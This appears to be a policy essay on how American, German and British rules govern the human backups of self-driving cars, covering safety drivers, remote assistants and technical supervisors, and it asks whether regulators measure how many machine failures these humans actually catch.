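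Tesla may well have counted the crashes its monitors prevented. Waymo published such a count for its safety drivers in 2020, based on simulations. Tesla could run the same simulations on its monitors' interventions if it kept the recordings, but not for a production Cybercab, which has no brake pedal for a monitor to press.

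## What the law requires of a human backup

No American rule required Tesla, before removing its safety monitors, to show how many of its cars' mistakes they had caught. A rule about human backups can require that a person be present, be qualified, be able to respond in time, or have their performance measured. An inspector can check presence and qualifications from paperwork, and most of the law requires only those two.

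In September 2026 Minneapolis was considering an ordinance that would put human "safety monitors" in robotaxis and pay them at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). Safety is a big part of the proposal, but protecting drivers' jobs is a bigger one, according to Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*. A monitor's presence is enough to protect a job, but to prevent a crash the monitor must also be paying attention and have a brake pedal and enough time to use it.

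### The recommendations after Tempe

The NTSB (2019) asked for more than presence. In December 2019 it sent out six recommendations from its investigation of the Tempe crash.

| Number | Addressed to | What the NTSB wanted |
|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require every developer testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how well companies monitor their safety drivers' engagement |
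| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for the risks of crashes and inattentive operators |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit |
| H-19-51 | The association of state motor vehicle officials | Tell the other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same as Arizona |
| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system for its tests |

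The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations. NHTSA left the self-assessments voluntary, and AV STEP, the review programme it proposed in January 2025, would also be voluntary. Developers with weak supervision have the least reason to take part. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes, but by then the backup has already failed to prevent the crash or had no chance to.

Arizona put its rules into statute in 2021. A company that wants to run cars with nobody inside must file a plan for dealing with the police and a statement that its cars meet certain conditions. For a car with a person at the wheel, the state requires little more than a driving licence and the ability to take over, a standard Uber's Tempe operation could have met on the night of the crash. Arizona did not adopt the expert review or the plan for inattentive operators.

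Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora in January 2021, so the recommendation addressed to it soon concerned a business it no longer owned.

### California's rules for safety drivers

California's rules come closer to what the NTSB wanted, though the state did not receive its own letter. On 28 April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the most significant update to these rules since it first permitted driverless cars in 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the rules for testing.

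A safety driver must have held a licence for three years, have no more than one penalty point, and not have caused a crash that injured or killed anyone. A conviction for driving under the influence disqualifies a person for ten years. The company's training must include "practical experience in recovering from hazardous driving scenarios". It must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system, much as Koopman and Osyk recommended.

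While the car is moving, the driver must either have "situational awareness" or be "actively monitoring the vehicle's operations and capable of taking over immediate physical control". The rules don't specify how a company should ensure this. They don't require a camera facing the driver or a second person, and they limit working hours only for heavy trucks. Uber's ban on phones was also meant to keep drivers attentive, and its managers caught 18 drivers breaking it.

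The company must also describe its safety case, including how it sets safety policy, manages risk, checks that its measures work and promotes safety among its staff. These are the standard parts of a safety management system, which Uber lacked. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review the description, a role similar to that of the expert group Arizona never set up.

But the fatigue rules cover the wrong people. A company must describe how it assesses and reduces fatigue among its remote drivers, who typically drive for a few minutes at a time, but not among its safety drivers, who may watch a car drive well for hours. The DMV could still raise the subject when it reviews a safety case.

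Before a company can test a car with nobody at the wheel, it must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver. That is far too few miles to show that a system is safe, though it is enough to expose a bad one. If the car had no dangerous failures in those miles, the company could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about one per 17,000 miles. Without their safety drivers, Waymo's cars in Phoenix would have had a contact about once every 133,000 miles, so most 50,000-mile tests would have included none.

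### California's rules for remote staff

California treats remote drivers much like safety drivers. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) calls a remote driver "akin to a test driver". Each remote driver needs a state permit, three years with a licence and a similarly clean driving record. The company has to train and certify the driver for each remote driving task.

California does not require remote assistants to have a permit. The DMV proposed one but dropped it after companies objected. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, assistants only give guidance while the car keeps control, and permits for staff who come and go often would be an "unnecessary burden". An assistant must be trained and certified for each type of request and hold "a valid driver's license". The rule doesn't specify which country must issue the license, so its wording does not exclude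 Waymo's agents in the Philippines.

The exemption depends on a clear line between advising and driving. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo could count as a Level 2 car for the tens of seconds when it is asking for help, which would make the agent a driver. California's definition of driving gives him some support because it includes recognising and classifying objects. The Waymo in Austin gave an agent that task when it asked whether the school bus had active signals. But the literature that Shi and colleagues review usually treats helping a car classify an object as assistance. The agent's wrong answer sent the car past the bus, so an agent's competence matters under either label, even if the agent never steers.

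Companies have to describe their response times, their average and maximum connection delays, and how they decide how many agents to have available, but the rules set no limits on any of these. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, complained that the proposed rules for remote driving contained no "communications latency requirements, monitoring requirements or staff-to-vehicle ratios". The final testing rules don't contain them either.

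The firmest deadline for remote staff is for answering calls from emergency officials. Since 1 July 2026, a company seeking or renewing a permit for driverless tests has had to certify that it runs a phone line for these officials, with enough staff that calls are "picked up within 30 seconds" by someone who knows the vehicle's situation. An official beside a car must be able to reach such a person just as quickly through the car itself. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes these deadlines as applying to self-driving companies generally.

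During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher waited on hold for much of a 53-minute call, so the 30-second rule addresses a real failure. But it covers only calls from officials. A company could answer every firefighter's call within 30 seconds while its cars waited ten minutes for an agent at dark traffic lights.

SB 1246, a state bill by Senator Dave Cortese, would go further by setting ratios for remote operators (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). Companies that broke its rules would face civil penalties, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). A ratio is easy to inspect, but it would have to be very strict to prevent a repeat of the blackout. If every car asks for help at once and each request takes 30 seconds, a company needs one agent for every four cars to answer the last one within two minutes. Waymo had one agent for every 43 cars in its fleet.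 A limit on waiting time would let companies choose between hiring more people and building cars that need less help.

### What companies have to report

California used to make companies report every "disengagement", meaning any time the self-driving system switched off or the driver took over. The DMV dropped these reports because they included routine and precautionary takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now file monthly reports of only the times a safety driver took over in response to a system failure.

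This is a better measure of the machine, but it can't show what share of failures the driver catches, because it leaves out the ones the driver missed. If a car runs a red light while its driver is looking at a phone, and nobody gets hurt, there is no takeover or crash to report.

The rules also don't make clear which takeovers count. They define a system failure as a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. Uber's software in Tempe did roughly what its engineers had programmed it to do, but the programming was inadequate. A company might decide that a driver who had to take over from similar software was not responding to a malfunction.

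The reports on stopped cars have a comparable gap. A stop counts as a "vehicle immobilization" only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Of the 1,593 long stops by Waymo's cars during the blackout, at most about 64 would have met the definition, because in the rest the car drove on by itself. A long wait for a remote assistant does not count if the car then drives on by itself, so the reports would miss most of the harm from having too few of them.

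### Bills in Congress

No federal law sets qualifications, staffing levels or response times for the people who back up self-driving cars. Senator Edward J. Markey was preparing a bill on remote staff in March 2026. His office (2026) said it was due "soon", but he had apparently not introduced it by early December.

Two other bills would help indirectly. The AV Safety Data Act, which Markey introduced in the Senate in January 2026, would make NHTSA collect figures on miles driven, unplanned stops and injuries, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026). With mileage figures, outsiders could calculate crash rates, which they now have to guess for Tesla. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would set national standards to keep self-driving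 cars from obstructing emergency crews. Neither summary mentions measuring how well remote staff perform.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Every such vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a human who can switch the system off and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. When the vehicle cannot continue within its normal rules, it must stop safely by itself, propose a manoeuvre and supply the data the supervisor needs to judge it. The vehicle must also refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

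This law requires the vehicle to alert the supervisor early enough for them to respond. The vehicle must also be able to reach a safe stop alone, so a slow answer should not cause a crash. The law is vaguer about the supervisor's own deadlines. It requires the supervisor to switch the system off and contact passengers "without delay" when necessary, but gives no number of seconds. When its qualification rules took effect in 2022, they were much stricter than California's, requiring an engineering degree or a technician's certificate in a relevant field. Engineering training may help a supervisor understand a sensor fault, but it would be little help in recognising a school bus's signals on a video feed.

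Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial. A person steering from a control station is legally the driver and has a driver's duties.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A company therefore cannot get a car authorised by promising that an attentive human will correct its mistakes. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

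Some authorised cars will need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is fit to drive and able to take control. While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for how it drives. The immunity can end if the car issues a "transition demand" and the person does not take over within the time allowed. The demand must be noticeable and give the person enough time to prepare, and the car must deal safely with a person who fails to respond. The user-in-charge remains responsible for things like insurance and the car's condition.

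For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. The operator, normally a company, must show that it is of good repute, financially sound and competent to do the job. The Act leaves the detailed duties, including any on staffing and response times, to later regulations.

Germany and Britain place responsibility differently. German law gives duties to an individual supervisor as well as to the vehicle's owner and manufacturer, so a supervisor who approved a manoeuvre on a misreading like the one in Austin could be the first to be held responsible. In Britain that would more likely be the licensed operator, which also decides how many staff to employ and how to word the questions they receive. But the British immunity covers only authorised cars, so a safety driver testing an unfinished one could still face prosecution, as Vasquez did in Arizona.

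### Whether any rule requires a catch rate

None of these rules requires a company to measure its human backup's catch rate.

| Backup | Qualifications | Time to respond | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California safety driver | Licence, clean record, training | "Immediate" control | Takeovers after system failures, but not missed failures |
| California remote assistant | Licence, training for each type of request | 30 seconds for emergency officials; no limit for cars | No error rate |
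| California remote driver | Permit, licence, clean record, training | Company describes delays; no limit | No error rate |
| German technical supervisor | Technical qualification, licence, training | "Without delay" | None |
| British user-in-charge | Fit to drive | Enough notice, and the car must cope if the person does not respond | None |
| British licensed operator | Good repute, sound finances, competence | Left to regulations | None in the Act |

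The NTSB's request that NHTSA check how companies monitor their drivers' engagement comes closest to a measure of the human backup. Such a check would probably have exposed that Uber wasn't watching its videos of drivers. But some Volvo employees drove into an obstacle while looking at it, which shows that an engaged driver can still miss a failure.

A small developer may not have enough dangerous failures to calculate a catch rate, which is an understandable reason for regulators not to require one. But California already collects some of the data it would need. It requires companies to report takeovers after system failures whatever their simulations predict, so they cannot leave out those they consider harmless. If companies also had to report the simulated outcome of every takeover, the DMV could compare the crashes that drivers prevented with those they did not, as Waymo did in 2020.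 For remote assistants, the DMV could require companies to plant requests with known answers and report the share that staff got wrong.

### Ben Green's objection

Requiring a human backup may do harm if nobody measures whether the backup works. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan (not Marc Green, the consultant who criticised the Tempe investigation), makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the software governments use in decisions about citizens, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore legitimise flawed software, because officials can adopt it on the assurance that a person will catch its mistakes. They also let the agency and the vendor shift blame to that person.

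Ben Green's argument describes Tempe well, although he was not writing about cars. A person can often see a car's mistake more easily than a caseworker can spot a bad risk score. Arizona would almost certainly not have let Uber's unfinished software drive at 45 mph with nobody inside. The person at the wheel made the test acceptable, but nobody outside Uber checked whether its safety drivers were watching the road.

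Defenders of oversight requirements can reply that an imperfect backup still prevents harm. Waymo's safety drivers in Phoenix prevented 27 of the 46 contacts that would otherwise have occurred, and missing the rest is a poor reason to remove them. A legal duty also gives regulators records to inspect, a permit to suspend and somebody to hold responsible. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers put people into automated systems for several purposes, only one of which is catching errors.

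The argument about protection is sound if the machine would be on the road anyway. If the backup is the reason a regulator lets a worse machine onto the road, the benefit can disappear. Suppose that a regulator accepts a machine that fails k times as often because a person with catch rate c is supervising it. The public is safer than with the better machine alone only if

k × (1 − c) < 1

If the human backup catches 59% of the machine's failures, the machine can fail up to about 2.4 times as often as an unsupervised one before the public is worse off. If the backup catches 20%, the limit is 1.25 times. A regulator who does not know the catch rate cannot tell whether requiring a backup has made up for accepting a worse machine.

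The reply about accountability also depends on who is held accountable. Suspending a company's permit gives it a strong reason to change how it designs the safety driver's job, while holding the driver responsible does little to change that design. The British Act addresses much of Ben Green's objection for authorised cars, because it does not count a watching human towards their safety and it protects the user-in-charge from blame for the car's driving. It does not solve the problem for tests, which need a human because the car is not yet good enough to drive without one.

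Ben Green would require institutions to show, before they adopt a system, that people can perform the proposed oversight. A self-driving company could do this by deliberately causing failures on a closed course and reporting how many its safety drivers caught, though drivers who expect a test will probably catch more than usual. California's DMV could ask for this evidence when it reviews a company's safety case.
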